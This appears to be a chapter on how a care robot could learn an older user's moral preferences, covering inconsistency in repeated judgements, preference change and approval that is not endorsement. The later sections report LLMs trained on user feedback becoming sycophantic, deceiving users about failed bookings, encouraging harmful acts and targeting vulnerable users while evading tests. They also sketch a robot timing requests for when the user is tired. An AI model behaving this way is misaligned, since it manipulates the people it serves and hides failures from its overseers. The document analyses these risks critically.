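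Forty people began and 20 finished, 17 of them computer science students and the other three from a philosophers' online group. The tools had 3, 9 and 8 users. Users found them acceptable, with average usability scores of 79.2, 71.4 and 73.1 against a threshold of 68, but the tools predicted later answers poorly. For example, the thought-experiment tool labelled four people utilitarian, but only one of them answered the new dilemmas in a way that fitted utilitarianism best. Of the roughly two dozen correlations Seakgwa computed between a tool's scores and the later answers, two were statistically significant, and chance alone would produce about one.

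Seakgwa suggests that people who aren't philosophers may not hold a single moral theory. The test was too small to show this, though it may be true. With eight or nine users, a tool would have needed a correlation of about 0.9 to stand out reliably, and with three users even that would not have been enough. Software errors also spoiled a few answers.

A robot that learns value weights doesn't require Maria to hold a theory. But she could like using its sliders as much as these tools and still get a profile that predicts her just as poorly.

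### The limit that inconsistency sets

Even a perfect profile can't predict every verdict, because Maria doesn't always give the same verdict on the same case. Suppose she would accept a reminder on nine out of ten mornings that look identical to the robot. Its best prediction is "accept" every time, and it will be wrong one time in ten. The robot could do better only with new information, such as how well she slept.

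Repeating cases gives an estimate of this limit. If Maria gives her usual answer with probability q, two independent answers to the same case match with this probability:

P(match) = q² + (1 − q)²

When q is 0.9, her repeated answers match 82% of the time. So if the robot observes that match rate, its profile can be at most 90% accurate on those cases. A score of 88% is close to that limit, but it would be disappointing if her answers nearly always matched.

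A score well above the limit is a warning sign of overfitting, where a model learns the noise in its data. *Misleading through Inconsistency* (2025) makes this point about a different task, labelling inconsistencies in political statements. Its researchers mistakenly had the same people label 190 items more than once, and some of the labels changed. They conclude that 100% accuracy is impossible on such a task and would indicate overfitting. They estimated a more realistic upper bound by simulating new sets of annotators from the existing ones.

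Repeats can also show whether personal profiles are worth having. Suppose two residents of a care home disagree about a case 40% of the time, while one resident asked twice gives different answers 18% of the time. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) proves that the difference between these two rates, here 22 percentage points, is half of a measure of lasting disagreement between people. If both rates were 18%, residents would differ from one another no more than from themselves, and one shared profile would work as well as many personal ones.

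Asking Maria to judge the same case again suits a home because no outside expert knows her preferences better than she does. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) compares two ways of monitoring people who judge language models' answers: checking them against an expert, and asking them to judge the same item again. In theory, asking again allows a smaller error if careful people nearly always repeat their judgements. But a person who says "fine" to everything is also perfectly consistent, so consistency doesn't prove that she was paying attention.

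### How often people change their answers

The best evidence on repeated moral questions comes from kidney allocation. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, by Boerstler and colleagues, reports ten-session studies with fewer than 50 people each. Participants changed their answers on controversial cases about 10 to 18% of the time on average. The spread was 14 to 15 percentage points, so some people hardly ever changed their answers while others did so often. Changes were more common when cases were difficult and when people took longer to respond.

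In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani and colleagues repeated the exercise on a larger scale. They analysed answers from 404 people who completed at least three of five sessions, usually about two days apart. Each session contained 60 comparisons of patients who differed on features such as years of life gained, number of dependants and past violent crimes. Six comparisons came up twice in every session. The researchers shuffled the order of the features and swapped which patient appeared on the left, so that people would not recognise the repeated cases.

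They made some of the six harder than others. In the two easiest, seven features favoured one patient and one favoured the other. In two more, two features favoured each patient and four were tied. In the last two, four features favoured each patient.

For each repeated case, they calculated response stability:

response stability = times the person gave her more common answer / times she saw the case

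Someone who chose Patient A in eight out of ten showings has a response stability of 0.8. On average, people gave their less common answer about 6 to 20% of the time, depending on the case, and did so more often on harder cases.

A departure rate of 20% means that two answers to the same case will differ 32% of the time (2 × 0.8 × 0.2), if the answers are independent. The measure makes people who saw a case only a few times look more consistent than they are, because it treats whichever answer they gave more often as their usual one. Someone who answered a case six times by tossing a coin would give the more common answer about 66% of the time on average, and so would appear to have a departure rate of only 34%.

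Keswani and colleagues argue that the changes were more than random noise because they were linked to difficulty, longer response times and the use of many features. The link with difficulty is weak support, because the Bradley–Terry formula also predicts more changes when two options are close, even for a person whose weights stay fixed and who simply makes mistakes. It would help the robot more to record why Maria found a choice hard than to record only that she did.

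### Whether the reasoning changes too

A person can change a few answers without changing how she decides, or change how she decides without reversing her answers to the repeated cases. To detect the second kind of change, Keswani and colleagues measured model stability in four steps:

1. Fit a simple model to one person's 60 answers from one session, and another to her answers from a later session.
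2. Ask both models to predict 10,000 random comparisons.
3. Count how often the predictions agree.
4. Correct for the agreement expected by chance.

The correction is (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement). If two models agree on 85% of comparisons and would agree on 50% by chance, model stability is 0.35 / 0.5 = 0.7. Stability fell only slightly as the time between sessions grew (correlation of −0.12).

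The researchers then split the participants at the middle value of each measure, which gave four groups.

| Answers to repeated cases | Models from session to session | People | How they used the patients' features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | Steady | 147 | Few at first, and fewer later |
| Steady | Changing | 49 | More at first, and fewer later |
| Unsteady | Steady | 55 | Many throughout |
| Unsteady | Changing | 153 | Many throughout, with shifting importance |

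People with steady answers tended to simplify how they chose over time. Someone might weigh a patient's dependants, drinking and years of life gained in the first session, but decide almost entirely by years gained by the fourth. We can't tell from her choices alone whether she worked out what matters most to her or grew tired of reading eight features per patient. In the first case, an AI system should follow her later choices; in the second, her earlier choices are the better guide.

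The 153 people in the last row showed no such direction. The importance they gave to different features kept shifting, and they answered faster than the 55 people whose answers were unsteady but whose models stayed stable. They may have answered partly at random or treated each pair of patients as a new problem.

These groups are rougher than they look in the table. Splitting at the median puts about half of the people on the unsteady side of each measure, however steady everyone is. Sixty answers are not many for estimating how someone uses eight features, so two sessions would produce somewhat different models even if the person's reasoning had stayed the same. Random answers make the models differ more, which may be one reason the two measures were strongly correlated (0.65). Simulating people with fixed weights and realistic error rates would show how much their models appear to change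 when their reasoning does not.

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) also reports that, in its data on judgements of harm, most people were more consistent than chance, but inconsistency varied by degree, with no separate cluster of bad annotators. Maria's robot should therefore estimate how consistent she is instead of classifying her as reliable or unreliable.

### What instability does to predictions

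Keswani and colleagues trained three kinds of model to predict the kidney choices. Two were neural networks trained on one person's answers, with a fifth held back for testing. The third was GPT-2, an old and small language model, which they trained on half of everyone's answers, pooled.

They report that error was 5 to 16 percentage points higher for people who were unsteady on both measures than for people who were steady on both. The gap was 16 points for one of the personal networks and only 5 for GPT-2. But GPT-2 made more errors than the personal networks in every group, so its smaller gap doesn't mean that it served unsteady people better.

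Part of the gap is unavoidable, because people who contradict themselves more often can't be predicted as accurately. But predictions for the unsteady group also got worse with time. When the researchers trained a personal network on one session and tested it on the following ones, its error grew with the number of questions since training in three of the four comparisons. Noise alone would keep the error high but wouldn't make it grow, so these people's choices were also drifting. The error grew less for the other participants.

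A good test result for a home robot's profile therefore applies only to the time of the test. A profile that predicted Maria's verdicts well in March needs another test in June, especially if her answers to repeated cases vary a lot.

### One answer or three

Instability matters more for precedents than for weights, because the robot repeats a bad precedent.

Suppose Maria departs from her usual view with probability p each time the robot asks about a case. If the robot asks three times and stores the majority answer, it stores the wrong one only if she departs at least twice:

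P(wrong majority) = 3p²(1 − p) + p³

At p = 0.2, this is 0.096 + 0.008 = 0.104.

| Chance that one answer departs | Majority of three departs | Majority of five departs |
|---|---|---|
| 6% | 1.0% | 0.2% |
| 10% | 2.8% | 0.9% |
| 20% | 10.4% | 5.8% |

Asking the same question three times almost removes the problem if people depart from their usual answer 6% of the time, but only halves it if they do so 20% of the time. People depart most often on hard cases, so repetition helps least where it is most needed.

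The robot can ask a third time only when the first two answers differ. It then stores the same answer as it would if it always asked three times, but the average number of questions falls to 2.32 at p = 0.2 and 2.11 at p = 0.06. Repeated questions, like the random checks on precedents, are still more worthwhile for messages about her health than for spoken reminders.

The table assumes that the answers are independent, that p stays the same and that her usual view hasn't changed. Asking all three questions in one evening would break the first assumption because she would remember her earlier answers. Asking only when she is exhausted after physiotherapy would break it too. If a shared cause, such as tiredness, makes all three answers identical half the time, and they are otherwise independent, the majority is wrong about 15% of the time at p = 0.2. If the answers always moved together, it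 would be wrong 20% of the time, the same as with a single question.

The robot should therefore ask its questions on different days and when the user is in different moods. It can also vary the wording, as long as it doesn't change the case.

### When a run of rejections is a change of mind

A change of mind and noise can produce the same response stability, because the measure ignores the order of the answers. Suppose Maria gives ten verdicts on the same reminder. Her response stability is 0.5 whether she accepts the first five and rejects the last five or alternates between accepting and rejecting. The first pattern suggests that she changed her mind, while the second suggests that she is undecided or that her verdict depends on something about those days that the robot is missing.

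A robot that considers the order of Maria's responses can estimate how likely it is that she has changed her mind. Suppose she used to accept this reminder 80% of the time, but would reject it 80% of the time if she had changed her mind, and there was a 5% chance that she had done so before this week. Each rejection is then four times as likely if she has changed her mind as if she hasn't. One rejection raises the probability that she has from 5% to 17%, a second in a row raises it to 46%, and a third to 77%.

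Three rejected reminders in a row are a good reason to ask Maria whether she has changed her mind, but not to rewrite her profile. If she hasn't changed her mind, she would reject three in a row only 0.8% of the time, but the robot is watching many kinds of decision. Across 30 of them, there is about a 21% chance that at least one will show such a run by accident.

### Asking again, forgetting and confirming

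The robot could give old verdicts less weight instead of asking. Suppose Maria accepted a reminder ten times two months ago and has rejected it twice this week. If a verdict loses half its weight every 30 days, the ten acceptances now count as 2.5 against 2 for the rejections, and the robot keeps reminding her. With a half-life of 15 days, the acceptances count as about 0.6, and the robot stops reminding her.

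Gradual forgetting needs no effort from Maria and works well if her views drift steadily. It handles noise poorly because it throws away old evidence that is still good and lets two bad mornings outweigh ten ordinary ones. It also loses her verdicts on rare situations. She may judge a suspected fall only once a year, and with a half-life of 30 days, that verdict would have almost no weight by the time of the next one.

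Keswani and colleagues see the same dilemma in existing methods. Some give recent choices more weight, which suits a real change of view, and others resist noisy answers, which suits random variation. A designer has to know which problem a user has before choosing between them, and often can't tell from the user's choices alone.

Asking Maria for her reason can often distinguish a change of mind from noise. If she says "The new tablets make me sleepy, so I take them later", that explains three rejections in a row, and the robot should change the time rather than the weights. If she says "I just didn't feel like it", the robot can wait before changing anything. Her explanation may be wrong, as people's reports of how they weighed factors in the kidney decisions sometimes seemed to be, so the robot should still check it against what she does over the following week.

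When a change looks lasting, the robot can confirm it by showing her both choices: "In March you wanted this reminder, and this week you stopped it three times. Shall I drop it?" When someone thinks hard about every case but answers repeated ones differently, Keswani and colleagues similarly suggest following that person's current preferences and pointing out the inconsistencies.

In practice the robot needs most of these remedies, starting with the easiest. It should obey a rejection at once but barely change the profile. If the rejections continue, it should ask why at a quiet moment. It should retire a precedent or change the weights substantially only after Maria confirms it. It should use gradual forgetting only for small matters that don't need a conversation, such as the volume of its voice.

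### Which view should govern

Even if we know that Maria has really changed her mind, we still don't know which of her views the robot should follow. Suppose she has a fall in January and tells the robot to prompt her to do her exercises every day, even if she grumbles. In February she rejects the prompt nearly every time. In May, when she is walking well again, she may be grateful for the prompts or think they ruined her winter.

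She formed the January view deliberately and foresaw her own grumbling, which is a reason for the robot to follow it. If the robot gives in at the first complaint, she can't use it to keep a resolution. But she now objects while doing the exercises, and that is also a reason to follow the February view. A competent adult can abandon a resolution, and she may have learned since January how much the exercises hurt.

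*Constructive Alignment* (2026) gives authority to a person's later view. Its standard, reflective endorsement, is whether she still supports how things went when she looks back with the preferences she has at the end. The paper argues that satisfying an immediate preference can lead to regret, while something that feels burdensome at the time may later seem worthwhile. Averaging Maria's January and February views would miss this, and might produce a rule she never wanted, such as a prompt every other day.

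But the robot has to act in February, when it doesn't know what Maria will think in May. Her answer also depends on when someone asks her, as *Constructive Alignment* acknowledges. She might be grateful in May and resentful by Christmas. A system can also earn approval at the end by changing what the person wants. Carroll, Foote and colleagues model preferences that change in this way in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, and warn that methods that assume fixed preferences may be unsound.

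Keswani and colleagues think that whether earlier or later preferences should prevail depends on why they differ. That seems right for the profile, but a robot also needs a rule for what to do when someone says no. Maria's present refusal should stop today's prompt, because it concerns her own body and she is able to decide. Her January request gives the robot a reason to mention it once and ask whether she wants to drop the exercises altogether. If she says yes after thinking it over, the robot should follow her new view. The earlier view should prevail without her agreement only when she can't give it, for example because she is unconscious or too confused to follow the question.

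Users can then correct the robot's methods in hindsight. If Maria often says in May that she wishes it had pressed her harder in February, she can tell it to press harder next time.

### From strangers' kidneys to Maria's care

In the kidney studies, members of the public chose between imaginary strangers. Keswani and colleagues acknowledge that medical professionals might decide differently, and that preferences may change more over longer periods than over the days their study covered. Maria's case also differs because she judges decisions that affect her own life.

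Some of these differences should make her steadier. She knows how a reminder at breakfast feels, whereas most participants had probably never thought about whether a patient's drinking should count against a transplant. The hardest kidney cases were deliberately balanced, with four features against four, and few decisions about a missed pill are that close. She also doesn't have to make 60 choices in about 22 minutes.

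Other differences should make Maria less consistent. The imaginary patients stayed the same from one session to the next, but her pain, sleep and company change daily, and her illness may progress. Mornings that the robot records as identical may be different cases to her. The participants were also younger than the people these robots are for, with only about 16% aged over 50. Most who began the study did not complete three sessions.

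The figure of 6 to 20% is a reason for the robot to measure how often Maria contradicts herself, but it is not an estimate of her rate. The robot can measure this by bringing back a few of her past decisions each month, on an ordinary day, and asking what she would want now.

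## When acceptance is not moral agreement

Maria could disagree with the robot's decision and still say "fine" to each reminder because arguing before breakfast is too much trouble. Her verdicts would be easy to predict and would stay the same whenever the robot repeated a case, but they wouldn't be endorsements, because she would not keep them after informed reflection.

### Why people let decisions pass

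| Why she accepts | Example | What might reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Habit | She has said "fine" to the morning reminder for months | She answers before the robot has finished speaking |
| Trust in automation | The robot tells her a pill is overdue, and she takes it although she remembers taking one at seven | She accepts even when the robot has the facts wrong |
| Fatigue | After physiotherapy she agrees to a message she would normally refuse | Her acceptances cluster at tiring times of day |
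| Poor information | She agrees to "an update for your family" without knowing that it includes her weight | She objects when she reads the message |
| Self-interest | The robot books the nurse for an hour that belongs to a neighbour, and she keeps quiet | She rejects the same mistake when it favours the neighbour |
| Persuasion | The robot tells her that most people her age keep their families informed | She would have refused before hearing this |

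The overdue pill is an example of automation bias, the tendency to go along with an automated system even when one's own evidence contradicts it. It is the most dangerous entry in the table because a second heart pill could harm Maria, and the robot would store the case as a success.

A user may accept a decision she knows is wrong because it benefits her. Ostermaier, Uhl and Krügel (2023), in a set of seminar slides titled *AI-Powered Moral Advisors*, report that people tend to take advantage of a bot's faulty decisions instead of correcting them. They call the human overseer "a placebo rather than a panacea". A user who gives verdicts on a robot's decisions is also an overseer, and she can't be relied on to report every mistake in her favour.

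Acceptance can still be moral agreement when the robot has persuaded the user. If the robot explains accurately what a missed dose does to Maria's heart and she changes her mind, she may well endorse the reminder. Her agreement is suspect if she would withdraw it on learning how the robot obtained it, as she probably would if the robot told her, "I asked you at nine because you usually say yes when you're tired."

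### How many precedents she would not endorse

Suppose the robot makes 100 decisions and Maria would endorse 70 of them. She accepts those 70. Of the other 30, she rejects 10 and lets 20 pass. The robot now has 90 precedents, and she would not endorse 20 of them, or 22%. In general,

unendorsed share = u × (1 − e) / (e + u × (1 − e))

where e is the share of decisions she would endorse and u is the share of the others that she lets pass.

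| Decisions she would endorse | She lets a third of the others pass | Two thirds | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 of 100 | 13% | 22% | 30% |
| 90 of 100 | 4% | 7% | 10% |

In this example, improving the robot's proposals reduces the share more than having Maria check them more closely. If she let only 10 of the 30 pass, the share would fall from 22% to 13%. If the robot instead proposed 90 decisions she would endorse, the share would fall to 7% with no extra effort from her.

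Tests that check a profile against Maria's verdicts can't detect this problem. She has overridden only 10 decisions in 100, which looks good. And if the robot correctly predicts that she will accept one of the 20 decisions she doesn't endorse, that counts as a success.

An average of 22% can also hide differences between kinds of decision. Say ten of the 100 decisions are messages the robot sends late in the evening, and Maria accepts all ten but would endorse only two. Then 80% of the evening precedents are bad, compared with 15% of the rest. The robot would do well to discount only her evening acceptances.

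This arithmetic holds the robot's proposals and Maria's views fixed. But the robot may learn to propose whatever she lets pass, and its proposals may change what she thinks is acceptable.

### Learning to win approval

ChatGPT provides a well-known example of training that gave too much weight to users' approval. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, then one of ChatGPT's models, that the company finished releasing on 25 April 2025. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic, or too eager to please. Besides flattering users, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

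OpenAI trains its models partly by rating their responses with several reward signals and making the higher-rated kinds more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked useful alone, together weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy.

An invented example shows how this can happen. A candid response scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on user ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If user ratings have a weight of 0.2, the candid response wins by 0.74 to 0.66. If their weight is 0.4, the flattering response wins by 0.72 to 0.68, so the model can learn to flatter even if nobody decided that flattery is good.

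Before the release, OpenAI tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process and relied on the users' response. It began withdrawing the update on 28 April. In an earlier statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

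OpenAI's account doesn't establish how much the thumbs data contributed. The company calls its assessment early, names several changes that may have played a part and gives no measurements. But the episode reveals a weakness in the testing, because thumbs ratings both helped to train the model and were among the measures in the user trial. A model that had learned to please users would naturally do well in that trial.

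Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied the same incentive in simulation. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model with safety training. It talked to simulated users, played by other language models, whose feedback marked especially good and bad conversations. The researchers retrained it on those conversations and repeated the process. They used four kinds of conversation:

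- In therapy-like talks, the model learned to encourage users who wanted to take drugs or commit violence.
- When a booking tool failed, it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip.
- When users asked whether to try something harmful, it learned to leave out the bad consequences.
- On political questions, it learned to agree strongly with users, however extreme their views.

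The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. At first every simulated user rewarded it, which is unrealistic for therapy, so in a later version only some of the therapy users did. Even when they made up just 2% of users, the model learned to recognise them and treat them badly while behaving properly with everyone else.

Countermeasures had mixed results. Adding ordinary safety examples did little in the therapy setting, even when they made up as much as 75% of the training data. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped, but in the booking setting the model stopped lying about bookings and instead steered users away from making them, which is harder to notice. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often found no change in the harmful models.

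All the feedback was simulated, and Williams and colleagues acknowledge that some of it is unrealistic. They argue that the results still matter if a small minority of real users would reward such behaviour. That seems plausible for flattery, but the simulation can't show how common such users are or how fast a model would learn from them.

### What a small robot could learn from approval

Maria's robot chooses from a short list of options, so it can't invent a story about a failed booking. It also receives a few dozen verdicts a month, whereas the therapy setting alone had 76,800 starting points for conversations. Elaborate manipulation is therefore unlikely unless the designers also let the robot talk using a language model.

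In simple cases, a robot needs little data to learn how to get acceptances that don't reflect moral agreement. Suppose it can ask Maria at ten in the morning or nine at night whether to send her daughter a health summary. She agrees 40% of the time in the morning and 80% of the time at night, when she is tired. A robot that optimises for acceptances will learn to ask at night. In 50 requests it gets 40 acceptances instead of 20, although her views on privacy haven't changed. If it doesn't record the time of day, it will also underestimate how much she cares about privacy.

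A care robot might be sycophantic mostly by staying quiet. For example, Maria dislikes being asked about her swollen ankles, so the robot stops asking. She then rates it more highly, even though her heart is getting worse.

The designers can remove the incentive by treating Maria's verdicts as evidence about her values rather than as a score to maximise. The robot would then choose when and how to ask for other reasons, such as whether she is alert, even if she refused more often. But errors would still build up in the case base, because the decisions she lets pass become precedents and the ones she rejects don't.

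Personalisation makes the incentive more worrying. The model in the simulation had to identify which users it could exploit, whereas a personal robot has one user and a long record of when she gives in. Williams and colleagues expect the effects to be worse in models trained for a single user, though they didn't test this.

### Changing what the user approves

A system can also influence the judgements it learns from. *The moral authority of ChatGPT* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2023) found that the chatbot gave inconsistent moral advice, which still influenced people's judgements in an experiment, even when they knew it came from a chatbot. The experiment had 767 participants, according to *ChatGPT and the influence on moral judgement*, a summary by the German research institute bidt. Participants underestimated how much the advice affected them, so asking Maria whether the robot has swayed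 her is not a reliable check.

Requiring the system to give reasons may not make people more discerning about its advice. *Justification optional* reports a preregistered experiment in which 1,269 people read a moral dilemma and received advice with or without an ethical justification. They followed unexplained advice as readily as explained advice, whether they believed it came from a chatbot or a person. The paper suggests that advice may offer an easy way out of a dilemma. If so, a robot would influence Maria most when she finds a decision difficult, which is also when it most needs her independent view.

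That experiment concerned an imaginary dilemma. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) also studied conflicts from people's own lives. The researchers asked 800 people to recall a conflict, such as one about excluding somebody, and discuss it with GPT-4o for eight rounds. They had instructed the model to treat some participants' actions as reasonable and morally acceptable, and others' as unreasonable and unacceptable.

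Other participants imagined themselves in a conflict where people on an online forum had judged them to be in the wrong, then read a flattering or critical reply. One experiment varied how warm and human the reply sounded. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) added another in the version published in *Science*, telling some people the reply came from an AI and others that it came from a person. The table gives the average difference between the flattered and criticised groups on seven-point scales.

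| Experiment | People | Belief that they were right | Willingness to repair the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, tone varied | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, stated source varied | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Own conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The measure of willingness to repair combined three questions, about apologising, making things better and changing one's own behaviour. In the live chats, the flattered group was about 10% less willing to repair than the criticised group. The flattered group also rated the responses 9% higher in quality and was 13% more likely to want to use the model again. A warmer tone didn't change people's judgements of the conflict. People trusted a reply less when told that an AI had written it, but the reply influenced their judgements just as much.

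These results are strong evidence that a short conversation can shift how people judge their own conduct. They don't show how much of the shift came from flattery, because the comparison model condemned the user. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they lacked a neutral comparison. The researchers also assigned the model's stance in the live chats without regard to who had been in the right, so some criticised participants may have become too willing to apologise.

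*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) did include a neutral AI, which presented several perspectives without taking sides. In an experiment with 1,099 people, one conversation with a flattering AI did not lead participants to blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than one with the neutral AI. The questions differed from those in the earlier research, but the result suggests that criticism may have caused part of the earlier difference.

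They also ran a three-week trial in which 1,364 people either talked to a flattering, neutral or challenging AI over 12 sessions or had no AI conversations. The flattered group was no less intellectually humble and no more certain of its views than the neutral group. But it came closer to preferring the AI over friends and family for advice, and was slightly less satisfied with real social contact (an average of 5.51 out of 7, against 5.70).

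A home robot that gives short reminders has less opportunity to flatter its user than a chatbot discussing a quarrel, but it may repeat the same decisions for years. *Morality and Artificially Intelligent Algorithms*, by den Hond and Moser, argues that even error-free decisions by AI systems can change people's morality, because morality and decision-making shape each other.

Suppose Maria thinks two interruptions a day are about right and will put up with one more. The robot makes three, and after a month three seems normal to her. It then makes four, and a month later five. She accepted each increase, but would have refused five at the start. No one can tell from the robot's records whether she has come to value the help or just got used to the noise. A week with two interruptions a day would let her compare the two levels.

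### Does delegation weaken moral skill?

People may also judge less well if they make fewer moral decisions themselves. A research brief from IEAI, an AI ethics institute in Munich, warns that relying on AI for ethical decisions could weaken people's ability to reflect and decide independently. In *The impact of intelligent decision-support systems on humans' ethical decision-making*, Poszler and Lange (2024) review the research on such systems. They note that scholars see uncritical deference as a problem and have called for more research on its effects.

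Misselhorn would reply that choosing between difficult scenarios exercises a user's moral judgement. Tassella, Chaput and Guillermin (2023), in *Artificial Moral Advisors*, go further and propose systems that help people notice and understand dilemmas. In their example, someone is about to turn on a washing machine when the electricity grid is strained, which might require a coal-fired power station to start up. The system could point out this conflict between comfort and ecology, which the person would otherwise have missed, and then present the relevant facts and options or suggest a choice.

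The reply is convincing for a system that keeps presenting new conflicts, but weaker for one that learns from precedents, because that system prompts the user less often as it improves. In Chaput's energy system, for instance, most of the questions came at the very start. Maria would likewise get most of her practice in the first weeks, and then hardly notice the system's decisions in the years that follow.

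How much this matters depends on what Maria delegates. Deciding when to be reminded about a pill takes little moral skill, and if the robot handles it she may have more energy for harder questions. Deciding what to tell her daughter takes more skill, because she has to imagine how her daughter will take the news and weigh that against her own wish for privacy. If the robot always makes that decision, Maria may become worse at noticing what is at stake, which would make her verdicts less useful to the robot.

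Direct evidence is scarce. Yildiz (2021), in *The Human in Command*, surveyed people at a consulting company and two hospitals about a system that learns from experts' choices in constructed cases. The system shows users how much each criterion matters and what percentage of the experts would take an action. Respondents mostly felt morally autonomous when using it, but they rated the importance of autonomy higher than the autonomy they felt. Too few people responded to validate the survey properly, and Yildiz did the research with the start-up that developed the system.

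Feeling autonomous is also different from judging well, and people in the ChatGPT experiment underestimated how much the advice had influenced them. A better study would give some users a robot that decides for them and others a robot that asks them about hard cases. After a year, both groups would face new dilemmas without a robot, and researchers would count how many relevant considerations each person noticed. Agreement with an expert's answer would be a poor measure of skill, since thoughtful people can disagree.

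### Which safeguards have evidence behind them

Most tests of safeguards have involved chatbots, and none of the experiments above measured whether a safeguard improved a store of moral precedents.

| Safeguard | Main target | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Don't count silence as acceptance | Habit and fatigue | No test in these studies |
| Review the decision later | Fatigue and poor information | No test in these studies |
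| Show opposing reasons | Persuasion and poor information | Indirect, and mixed |
| Scrutinise a sample of acceptances | All six causes | One suggestive episode at OpenAI |
| Ask about satisfaction and rightness separately | Flattery | Studies show why it is needed, not that it works |
| Tell users that the source is an AI | Persuasion | Cheng and colleagues tested it and found no protection |
| Let users choose a less flattering style | Flattery | Ibrahim and colleagues tested it, and most users chose flattery |
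| Have another model remove harmful training examples | Manipulation | Williams and colleagues tested it in simulation, with mixed results |

The easiest remedy is not to count silence as acceptance. Suppose that of the 70 decisions Maria endorses, she says yes to 40 and nothing about 30. Of the 20 she accepts without endorsing, she says yes to 5 and nothing about 15. If only a clear yes creates a precedent, the robot stores 45 cases instead of 90, and the share she wouldn't endorse falls from 22% to 11%. The robot learns half as fast, which is a reasonable trade-off. However, this doesn't filter out an automatic "yes, fine", and a robot that demands a spoken answer every time will get many more of those.

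A delayed review could catch some of them. The robot would treat a new precedent as provisional and go over it with Maria the next afternoon, when she is rested and can read its message. It should remind her what it knew at the time, or she may approve of a careless decision because it happened to turn out well. Her later answer isn't necessarily better, so a review should add her reasons to the record instead of automatically replacing her first verdict.

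Opposing reasons are harder to assess. Before sending a message, the robot could point out that Maria's daughter may start ringing every morning. This would give Maria information she may lack, but *Justification optional* suggests that the reasons attached to advice don't necessarily change how readily people follow it. The experiment tested only reasons for the advice, so it remains unclear whether reasons against it would have an effect.

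The reasons may be unreliable if a language model writes them. When the trained models in the therapy simulation wrote out their reasoning, they almost always justified harmful advice by appealing to the user's wellbeing. Maria's robot would do better to take its opposing reasons from decisions she has rejected, since it can show her the actual cases.

Users may not welcome an AI that challenges them. Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people try a flattering, a neutral and a challenging AI without labels, and 54.6% most wanted to continue with the flattering one. Those people were more likely to say that it understood them best, but no more likely than the others to say that their choice gave the most useful advice. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), participants rated an objective AI persona 3.66 on average for respect and the most sycophantic one 4.47. The objective persona also scored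 lowest on satisfaction. A designer who judges opposing reasons by how much users like them will probably remove those reasons.

That is a reason to ask about satisfaction and moral approval separately. "Was that annoying?" and "Was it right to tell her?" can have different answers, and only the second answer should affect a precedent about telling the daughter. But satisfaction may still influence the moral answer. Participants in the live chats also rated the flattering model 9% higher for moral trust, which covers qualities such as truthfulness and integrity. They called it objective or fair about as often as other participants described the critical model that way. Maria might likewise think a decision was right because she likes the robot. A more concrete question, such as whether she would want a friend's robot to do the same, may better separate moral approval from satisfaction, though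 this too needs testing.

Sampling accepted decisions does not depend on why Maria accepted them. The robot could pick some at random for its monthly repeats of past decisions and show her the facts and the options it passed over. OpenAI's expert testers did something similar when they noticed a problem that users' approval had hidden. One episode can't show how often such scrutiny works, but it shows that OpenAI needed a rule for acting on the testers' doubts. The company has since promised to let such concerns block a release even when user tests look good.

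Maria's robot needs a rule like that too. If she reviews 30 acceptances and no longer agrees with 7, the true share she doesn't endorse could plausibly be from 12% to 41%. That range is too wide for comparing one month with the next, but it is enough to show that her acceptances can't all become precedents. If most of the seven involve evening messages, the robot should stop creating precedents from those and ask her about them in the morning.
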